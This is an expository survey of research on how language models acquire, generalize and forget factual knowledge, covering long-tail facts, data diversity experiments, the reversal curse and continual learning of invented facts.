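Most facts on the web appear in very few documents. Researchers call these facts the long tail. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that each tenfold increase in a model's parameters adds about the same number of percentage points to its accuracy on rare facts. In BLOOM, a family of openly released models, a straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of model size explained 98% of the variation.

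Rare facts appear less often in the training data, and they also compete with the rest of that data for space in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing useful biographies of invented people with seven times as much text about other invented people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models stored about a twentieth as much information from them as they did without the extra text. The loss disappeared when the extra text instead repeated the same 1,000 people. Starting each useful biography with a special marker, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

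Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web text and found that models could abruptly start learning the biographies as their share of the training tokens rose. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when their share was 25% or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share, then reached 80% at a 40% share.

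Longer training didn't remove the threshold. With the share at 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy remained near zero. About 1,000 exposures were enough to fill Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were trained on biographies alone.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of packing a limited space with whatever is worth most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, the same form as the parameter term in the scaling laws. Using one more bit of capacity for web text then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). Using it for biographies lowers their loss by p, the frequency of a single fact within the biographies. If biographies make up a share r of the mixture, storing the fact lowers the total loss more only when

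$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

More training increases the number of exposures but doesn't change either side of this inequality. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so it gains less from devoting more capacity to them and can store rarer facts instead. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the threshold frequency was inversely proportional to M^1.15, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.28. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

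The same reasoning suggests that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more of them. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each appeared twice as often, the larger model answered correctly on 37% of the full set. Keeping 56% raised this to 40%, but at 62.5% the frequency of each biography fell back below the threshold, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short restatements of the key facts worked even better than removing biographies. Restatements that added 30% to the length of the biographies increased the number of facts learned about 20-fold.

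Real sources are more varied than the data in these experiments. Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, an open model, yet models do learn facts that appear in Wikipedia. Many of those facts also appear elsewhere on the web, and the models are much larger than the ones in these experiments. Facts in a mixed source appear at different frequencies, so learning from it would probably not show a single sudden jump. Gu and colleagues found a gradual version of the pattern in three families of released models. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact was, and larger models had generally learned facts about less popular subjects.

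### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If knowing rare facts requires a large model, then it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how many rare facts it knows. This would be useful because many companies don't publish their models' parameter counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) built a test for this from 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and dropped 89 after checking for ambiguous names and wrong answers. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by reasoning. Some ask for the founding year of a minor museum, and others ask for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist and one piece of evidence, such as a paper.

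Li first gave the test to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. He then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The latest version includes models released up to June 2026.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
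|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7 to 17.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

These estimates are very rough. Only two of the open models Li used to fit the line had more than about one trillion parameters, so the top of the table is mostly extrapolation. Refusals also distort the results, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Losing five points to refusals is enough to halve the estimated size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but on one of the harder levels Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.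 Refusals probably also explain the low figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Li treats estimates affected by refusals as lower bounds.

The first version, in April 2026, took off points for wrong answers. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that Li's code didn't score the levels as he had described and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty. Li then removed the penalty, which changed the estimates for individual models much more than it changed the general relationship between size and score.

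That relationship is relevant to whether developers still need large models. By some estimates, the model size needed to reach a given score on standard benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If the same were true of factual knowledge, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.29 points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

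Li takes this to mean that factual knowledge doesn't compress. The data rule out rapid progress in storing facts, but slow progress remains possible. The upper end of his 95% interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which would be equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times as large each year. Halving every 3.5 months would be equivalent to making it almost 11 times as large each year.

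Scores on reasoning tests, by contrast, rose steadily. Open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Newer models have thus become much better at such problems without a matching gain in the number of obscure facts they know. Storage measurements can give a rough upper limit on how many facts fit in a model of a given size, but they can't show how well the model reasons, plans or uses those facts.

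A model may store a fact but be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, with one biography per person in a single fixed wording. These models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but the same researchers had earlier found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the people in the biographies.

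## Controlled experiments on the variety of training data

Researchers isolate the effect of breadth by holding the amount of training data fixed and changing how many different tasks or wordings it contains. They can do this precisely only with artificial data, where it is clear what counts as a different task or wording. Most of these experiments therefore use small models and simple problems.

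### The number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked whether a model trained on a limited number of tasks can do new ones. They used transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, but trained them on numbers instead of text. Each task was a hidden rule for turning eight input numbers into one output:

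$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

Here x holds the inputs, w holds the eight coefficients that define the task, and ε is random noise. Each prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs that follow the same rule, and the model predicts each output from the pairs before it. This is a simple case of in-context learning, because the model must infer w from the examples in the prompt.

Before training, the researchers drew M sets of coefficients at random, each defining one task, and built each training prompt from one set. In the main comparison, every model processed 128 million prompts, so a model trained on 64 tasks got about 2 million prompts per task, and a model trained on 32,768 tasks got about 3,900. The researchers then tested the models on newly drawn coefficients.

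They compared the models with two statistical methods. The lookup method keeps a list of the M training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples in the prompt, and averages them, with much more weight on the better fits:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Ridge regression uses no list and calculates the coefficients directly from the examples:

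$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

X and y contain all the inputs and outputs so far, and the σ² term pulls the estimate toward zero when there are few examples. Lookup is optimal on the training tasks, and ridge regression is optimal on average over all possible tasks.

For example, suppose a model has to predict order totals, and every customer in its training data paid either $2 or $5 per unit. A new customer pays $3. After one order for a single unit, the lookup method estimates a price of $2.01, and further orders move the estimate closer to $2, the nearest price on its list. Ridge regression estimates $2.40 after one such order, $2.82 after four and $2.95 after sixteen.

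With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the lookup method, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks they performed more like ridge regression, and at the largest numbers of tasks they nearly matched it on new ones.

To find where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues trained the models on more prompts without adding tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra prompts moved the models' predictions away from ridge regression and made the models worse at new tasks. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra prompts moved the predictions closer to ridge regression and improved performance on new tasks.

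The result above the threshold is surprising because training minimizes error on the training tasks, where lookup is the better method. The models may not have trained long enough to memorize so many tasks. To check this, the researchers trained a smaller model for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. This makes the explanation less likely, although a much longer run could give a different result.

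The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complex. It was roughly 16,000 training tasks when each task had 8 coefficients, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. The models evidently didn't need training tasks close to every task they would later face. Among the smaller models, adding layers raised the threshold, perhaps because a model that can memorize more tasks needs more variety before a general method becomes easier to learn than memorizing.

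These numbers can't be applied to language because there is no agreed way to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. So it isn't known whether a given collection of web pages is above or below such a threshold.

### The range of tasks

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead restricted the range of training tasks. It represented each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, trained models only on points within a certain angle of one pole, and tested them on the whole sphere. The test tasks included those near the opposite pole, where each coefficient is close to the negative of its value at the training pole.

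Models trained on a region narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside or near it, while models trained on a wider region did about equally well everywhere. The threshold moved to about 135° when the researchers added noise, but it was the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

The region missing from training is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, the points within 120° of a pole cover about 94% of the sphere's surface, and those within 135° cover more than 99%, so the models that generalized had trained on nearly the whole space of tasks. In three dimensions, a 120° region covers only 75% of the surface, but the threshold was still about 120°. The distance between the new tasks and the training tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of the space that is missing.

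Goddard and colleagues also varied both the number of tasks and their range across 480 models. Models trained on few tasks memorized them and failed on new ones. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region could solve new tasks only within that region. Good results on distant tasks required both many tasks and a wide range.

Narrow training had one advantage. When the prompt contained only a few examples, the specialized models outperformed ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks within their training region. Their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers, so they needed fewer examples.

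Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically when added variety helps a simplified transformer. In their tasks, some coefficients vary a lot and others hardly at all. A simple measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks is

$$m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{variance of coefficient } i \text{ in the test tasks}}{\text{variance of coefficient } i \text{ in the training tasks}}$$

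where d is the number of coefficients. Suppose there are two, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in training. If the test tasks have the same variances, m is 1. If the test tasks have them the other way round, m is about 4.6.

The full measure also accounts for noise and for the limited number of tasks and examples. Letey and colleagues used it to rank test sets by difficulty for an ordinary two-layer transformer, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual one. The simple ratio reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from the match between training and test tasks.

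Training on more distinct tasks lowers the error when the training tasks match the test tasks well, but can raise it when the test tasks depend mainly on coefficients that hardly varied in training. A likely reason is that the additional tasks bias the model more strongly toward small values of these coefficients, so it gives too little weight to examples that show larger ones.

Letey and colleagues also found that matching the training tasks to the test tasks is not always best. A model limited to a few distinct training tasks can do better if those tasks vary along fewer directions than the test tasks do, because it then learns the most important directions well. This advantage weakens as the number of tasks grows, and training that is much too narrow always does worse.

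### The wording of facts

Varied training data helps models learn facts as well as tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about some of the people and tested them on the others. Accuracy was 9.7% for models trained on one biography per person and 96.6% for models trained on five that differed in wording and sentence order.

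A likely reason is that when the employer always comes after the birth city and the university, a model can learn to predict it from all the preceding text, but a question supplies only the name. Reordering the sentences makes the other clues unreliable, so the model has to connect the employer to the name itself.

Fine-tuning on questions after pretraining did not make up for the missing variety. But when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about some of the people into the training text from the start, the model answered over 85% of questions about the other people correctly, even with only one biography per person. The model apparently needs to encounter facts used in different ways while it is storing them, whether through different wordings or through questions.

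Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied the effect of wording while holding the length of training constant. Their data had no real words. Each of 100 facts was a pair of tokens, and each of ten templates was a pattern of filler tokens with two slots for the pair. They varied the number of templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine, and then tested the model on each fact in templates where it had not seen that fact.

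All the models eventually learned to complete every fact in its familiar templates, though they took longer when the facts appeared in more of them. In unfamiliar templates, the results depended on how the templates differed. For some kinds of template, models trained with very little variety never learned to recall the facts, however long they trained. An intermediate number of templates worked best in a short training run, but the models given the most variety overtook the others in a longer one.

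The model had enough capacity to avoid these failures. Behnia and colleagues gave a new model the layers that convert tokens into internal values and back again, copied from a model trained on varied data. When they trained the rest of the new model on data with little variety, it learned to recall facts in unfamiliar templates. So weights that would solve the problem existed, but training on the narrow data alone didn't produce them.

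These results suggest that the wholesale firm would do better to write out each procedure in several ways than to train repeatedly on the same manual. However, the results come from models trained from scratch. A large pretrained model has already learned many ways to say the same thing, so experiments on teaching such models new facts are more relevant to the firm.

### The reversal curse

Even when training data words a fact in varied ways, a model can fail to recall the fact in reverse if every version presents it in the same direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) identified this problem. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. When they gave the models the description and asked for the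 name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that small models stored a fact and its reverse separately. A model that predicts the next token learns to produce the film after the name, but nothing in that training requires it to learn the reverse.

According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. A common fact will probably appear on the web in both directions, but a rare one may not. The paper's remedy was to train on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of compute.

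The training method also affects the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. On one reversed test, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The reversal curse therefore results from training on text in one direction, and developers can reduce it by changing either the text or the training method. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how often current models have the problem.

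### Reasoning data in pretraining

Experiments on larger language models can't control variety as precisely. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One trained only on a general collection of web text, mathematics and code. The other three trained on mixtures that were one-fifth reasoning data, mostly questions with answers in mathematics, code and science.

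The researchers had two sets of reasoning data. The large one had 336 billion tokens, covered many subjects and was of uneven quality. The small one had 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long worked solutions, 71% of them in mathematics. After pretraining, the four models had these average scores, in percent:

| Reasoning data used | Overall | Mathematics | Science | Code | Commonsense and reading |
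|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 |

The large set beat the small one by about 9.1 points. Akter and colleagues attribute this to the large set's scale and diversity, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects, and the sets also differed in quality.

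Repetition may explain part of the gap. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, so the model trained on the large set never had to repeat any of it. If the examples in the small set averaged 10,000 tokens, the model trained on that set would have gone through them about 17 times. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to repeated text, training on the same text 17 times helps only about as much as training once on 11 times as much new text. To isolate diversity, an experiment would have to compare two sets of equal size and similar quality, one covering many subjects and the other only a few.

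The advantage of the large set lasted through later training. After Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the small set, the model pretrained on the large set scored 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for the model pretrained on the small one. This is a fairly strong result, because only the model pretrained on the small set had already seen the fine-tuning examples. The model with no reasoning data in pretraining still scored below both, even with twice as much fine-tuning.

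Broad data was more useful than carefully chosen solutions for building general ability in pretraining, but less useful for refining it afterwards. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the small set and only 31.5% after fine-tuning on the large one, although the large set was better for following instructions.

The scores also give a rough idea of how far gains spread from one subject to another. Mathematics made up 56% of the large set, and mathematics scores rose by 28 points, while commonsense and reading scores rose by less than one point. Science scores rose by 7 points, but the large set included science questions, so this isn't clear evidence that practice in mathematics or code helps with science. A test of transfer would add data from one subject and measure the effect on another that the added data doesn't cover. Muennighoff and colleagues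 came closer to such a test when they found that Python code could partly replace missing English text, though they measured general language tasks and not reasoning in particular.

### Text from more children

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, found that variety in the training data improved one measure without clearly improving another. They trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes. Each model got 100,000 words from the homes of 1, 3, 10 or 18 children.

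Models trained on speech from more children were better at predicting new text from the whole group. Going from 1 child to 18 lowered the error by about 0.36 bits per word on the fitted line. But scores showed no clear trend on Zorro (p = 0.28), a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, or on a second grammar test.

The better prediction came largely from a closer match between the training and test text. The similarity of their word frequencies explained 93% of the differences between models, while the number of children explained 67%. All the test text came from the same 18 children, so training on all of them covered more of the names, objects and routines in it. Feng and Frank didn't test whether variety would help with text from a child outside the group.

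Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Models trained on the speech around one child predicted new speech from the same home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from a model's training text. Grammar is much the same from home to home, so 100,000 words from one family may contain nearly as many examples of it as 100,000 words from eighteen.

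The null result is limited to very small models and very little text. When Feng and Frank repeated the experiment with 250,000 words, one method of scoring Zorro showed a small benefit from including more children (p = 0.044), but the main method did not (p = 0.085). They don't claim that variety never helps with grammar, but their experiment does show that a model can improve at predicting a varied collection of text without improving in general language ability.

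### Generalization beyond the training range

Some researchers argue that models generalize very little beyond the range of their training data, however varied it is. Goddard and colleagues cite several experiments that support this view. Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the kind of rule that linked inputs to outputs, and transformers mostly failed even after training on diverse tasks. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz kept the rules but changed the distribution of the inputs, and transformers also failed. Goddard and colleagues suspect that those training inputs varied too little, and their own tests give this some support.

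Similar failures occur on standard mathematical problems. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to solve systems of 20 equations with 5 unknowns. When the target values came from a different distribution, its accuracy fell much more than that of gradient descent, a standard numerical method. But another type of network, applied repeatedly, had errors 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's on such targets. Some of the failure is therefore due to the model's design, and more varied data might not be the best way to fix it.

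The regression experiments contradict the strongest form of the claim, that models can only pick out the closest thing they have trained on. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, models above the threshold did much better on new tasks than the lookup method, which can only combine tasks from its list. In the one by Goddard and colleagues, a model trained within 120° would have a squared error of about 0.85 on tasks at 175° if it chose the nearest training task. Models trained on enough tasks had errors below 0.04, the cutoff Goddard and colleagues set for generalization.

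The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models can handle new combinations of factors that varied in training but not factors that never mattered there. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. The outputs of those test tasks depended on combinations of inputs that had made no difference in training. In the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, every coefficient varied widely across the training tasks, although some combinations of values were missing. The analysis by Letey and colleagues is also consistent with this claim, since errors are largest on tasks that depend on coefficients that hardly varied in training.

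If this is right, more data of the same kind would not prepare the wholesale firm's assistant for every new case. An assistant trained on refunds of many sizes and customers of many types might well handle a combination that was missing from its training data. But if all the refunds in that data were in dollars, nothing in it would have taught the assistant to check the currency.

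## Experiments that teach a model one thing after another

In most of the experiments so far, models trained on all their material mixed together, but the wholesale firm's procedures change from month to month. Retraining the assistant on everything each time would be expensive, but if it trains only on the new material, it may lose some of what it learned before. To measure this loss, researchers teach a model one thing after another and keep retesting it on the earlier material.

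### Why new training erases old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights contribute to many answers, so changing a weight to correct one answer can make others wrong. Suppose a firm's model has only two weights and estimates how many days a refund takes. It uses the first weight for every refund and adds the second if the refund is in a foreign currency. Both weights are 5, so it correctly estimates that foreign refunds take 10 days. The firm then trains it only on domestic refunds, which take 3 days. Training lowers the first weight from 5 to 3, and the estimate for foreign refunds falls to 8 days, although they still take 10.

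Weights of 3 and 7 would give the right answer for both kinds of refund, and training on both would find them. But training on domestic refunds alone measures only the error on domestic refunds, so it never raises the second weight. More generally, each training step changes the weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where L_new is the loss on the new material, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L_new is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. For a small step, the loss on the old material changes by about

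$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The old loss falls too if the two gradients point in similar directions, but rises if they point in opposing directions. The first formula doesn't depend on the old loss, so training continues either way.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment that McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, until it got them all right, and then 17 that involved adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. Researchers already knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but they had expected the effect to be mild.

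French's earlier workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, reports that Hetherington almost eliminated this interference by first training a network on a large body of similar material. Language models get a great deal of such preparation in pretraining, so one might expect them to forget much less than McCloskey and Cohen's network did.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new material, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which lowers performance on old material.

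In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that networks can become worse at learning as they train on a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% of the test images right in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

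In another experiment, the researchers added new image classes five at a time and kept training on the old ones, so that forgetting could not explain the result. At first, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes, it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. A growing number of its units had become almost permanently inactive. Resetting a few little-used units at each step prevented the decline, so loss of plasticity isn't inevitable.

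Dohare and colleagues didn't run such tests on large language models because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Experiments that teach a language model a few dozen facts are much too short to show whether it would eventually lose plasticity.

### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretrained language models could learn facts one at a time. They invented twenty facts and fine-tuned models from the open Qwen3 family on each in turn, without going back to earlier ones. In the main experiment, they used LoRA, a technique that freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They merged the additional weights for each fact into the model before starting the next.

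One of the invented facts was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training, the researchers asked five types of question:

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behavior? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
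| Composition | Would a Zorvathine container stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

A model that answers the container question by stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C has recalled the fact but hasn't used it. O'Neill and colleagues counted such an answer as right under lenient grading and wrong under strict grading. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model states a fact without applying it.

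One study compared teaching a model a fact by repeating the same sentence in two formats with teaching it through 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and short scenarios in which the fact mattered. After a model had learned a single fact, the gap between lenient and strict scores was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 with varied examples.

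Eight times as much training on the repeated statement didn't consistently help the model apply the fact. Varied examples helped even when they contained only rewordings and simple recall questions, so the model wasn't just copying conclusions from its training data.

The difference was larger after the model had trained on all twenty facts. Under strict grading and excluding counterfactual questions, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a different set of invented facts, the results were 2.9% and 36.8%.

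Lack of space can't explain the forgetting. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 4 billion parameters could hold 8 billion bits, and twenty sentences contain a negligible fraction of that. Even a model already at that limit would have to lose very little to store them.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, with a copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher had the new fact in its prompt, and the student was trained to match the teacher's predictions without it. In off-policy distillation, the student trained on answers the teacher had written, and its final accuracy on the earlier facts was 13%. In on-policy distillation, it trained on answers it had just written, and accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on how the researchers measured the difference between the two models' predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples still did better,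 at 46%. These final scores reflect both how well each method taught the facts and how much the model later forgot.

Even the most successful training, which taught the model twenty facts with varied examples, lowered its average score on 100 unrelated questions and instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the relevant fact in this model's prompt, it answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with 45.6% from its weights alone. The wholesale firm would therefore do better to keep facts in the prompt when they fit.

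These experiments are small. The main sequences used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the larger model in the study had only 8 billion. Most of the invented facts contradict ordinary knowledge, whereas a new refund limit would not. O'Neill and colleagues work for Baseten, which sells model hosting and training, although their results do not make a strong case for writing facts into weights.

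### The effect of later training

To find out what made the earlier facts last, O'Neill and colleagues varied the training for an original fact separately from the training for ten facts that followed it. They repeated this with 24 original facts:

| Training for the original fact | Training for the ten later facts | Final accuracy on the original fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
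| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statements | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points, while using varied examples for the original fact made no clear difference. If the firm wanted its assistant to remember January's invoice rules, it would therefore do better to use varied examples when teaching the rules for February and March.

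One possible reason is that a model can reduce its loss on a single repeated sentence by making that sentence more likely after almost any question. Varied examples discourage this because different prompts require different answers. The model's mistakes fit this explanation. When it had learned a fact from repeated statements and could no longer answer any questions about it, 68.8% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding: after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers to those facts become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

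But repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did over the same number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this, so part of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the updates were interfering with each other because they overlapped. They added a penalty that pushed each update to respond to different directions in the model's internal values from those used by earlier updates, which made the updates more nearly orthogonal. The idea that overlap causes interference is old. French had found that forgetting was worst when a network represented different items in similar ways and its outputs were far from the new targets.

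On a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty reduced the average overlap between updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on application and composition questions about the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The updates barely overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little to remove. A question can also activate several updates at once, even if they respond to different parts of the model's internal values.

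### Traces of forgotten facts

A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain some effect of having learned it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to a sentence stating each fact and put it on a scale where 0 is the value before training on the fact and 1 is the value immediately afterwards:

$$\text{trace} = \frac{\log P_{\text{now}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}{\log P_{\text{after training}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}$$

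In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. The median trace in these cases was 0.69, meaning that 69% of the gain in log-probability remained.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a trace of 0.69 can still mean a large loss of probability. If training raised the log-probability of the Zorvathine sentence from −40 to −10, a trace of 0.69 would put it at about −19. The sentence would still be nearly a billion times more likely than before training, but about 11,000 times less likely than immediately after it.

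It isn't clear that the trace amounts to knowledge of the fact. The evidence for the trace relies on one sentence per fact, and some of the increase could come from the model getting used to this kind of sentence, which every later fact would reinforce. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't show that anyone could recover the answers from the model's internal states, which would be better evidence of hidden knowledge.

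Early researchers used a more direct test of forgetting. They trained the network on the old material again and measured how long it took to relearn it. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly. Later studies found that relearning wasn't always this fast, and that some forgetting was more complete.

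Evidence from other language models also suggests that some forgotten abilities remain. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which old behavior returned when the prompt looked less like the recent training data. That would fit a model that still has the old ability but treats most prompts as examples of its newest task.

### How far training moves a model

O'Neill and colleagues worried about the size of their updates partly because of a result from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. It links forgetting to how much training changes a model's outputs on the new task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

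$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability the original model gives answer y for prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows when the trained model gives little probability to answers that the original favored. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over prompts from the new task, so they could calculate it without the old data.

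They studied this most closely in a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it to say whether a digit was even or odd, which it could do by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the original network assigns 40% to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to odd digits, and further training cuts the odd digits to 1%. If "4" stays four times as likely as "8", the divergence between the original and new probabilities is about 1.6. If "8" rises to 98% and "4" falls to 1%, the divergence is about 3.2. The network solves the task equally well in both cases.

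The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight change, which many older methods try to limit, explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. In language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

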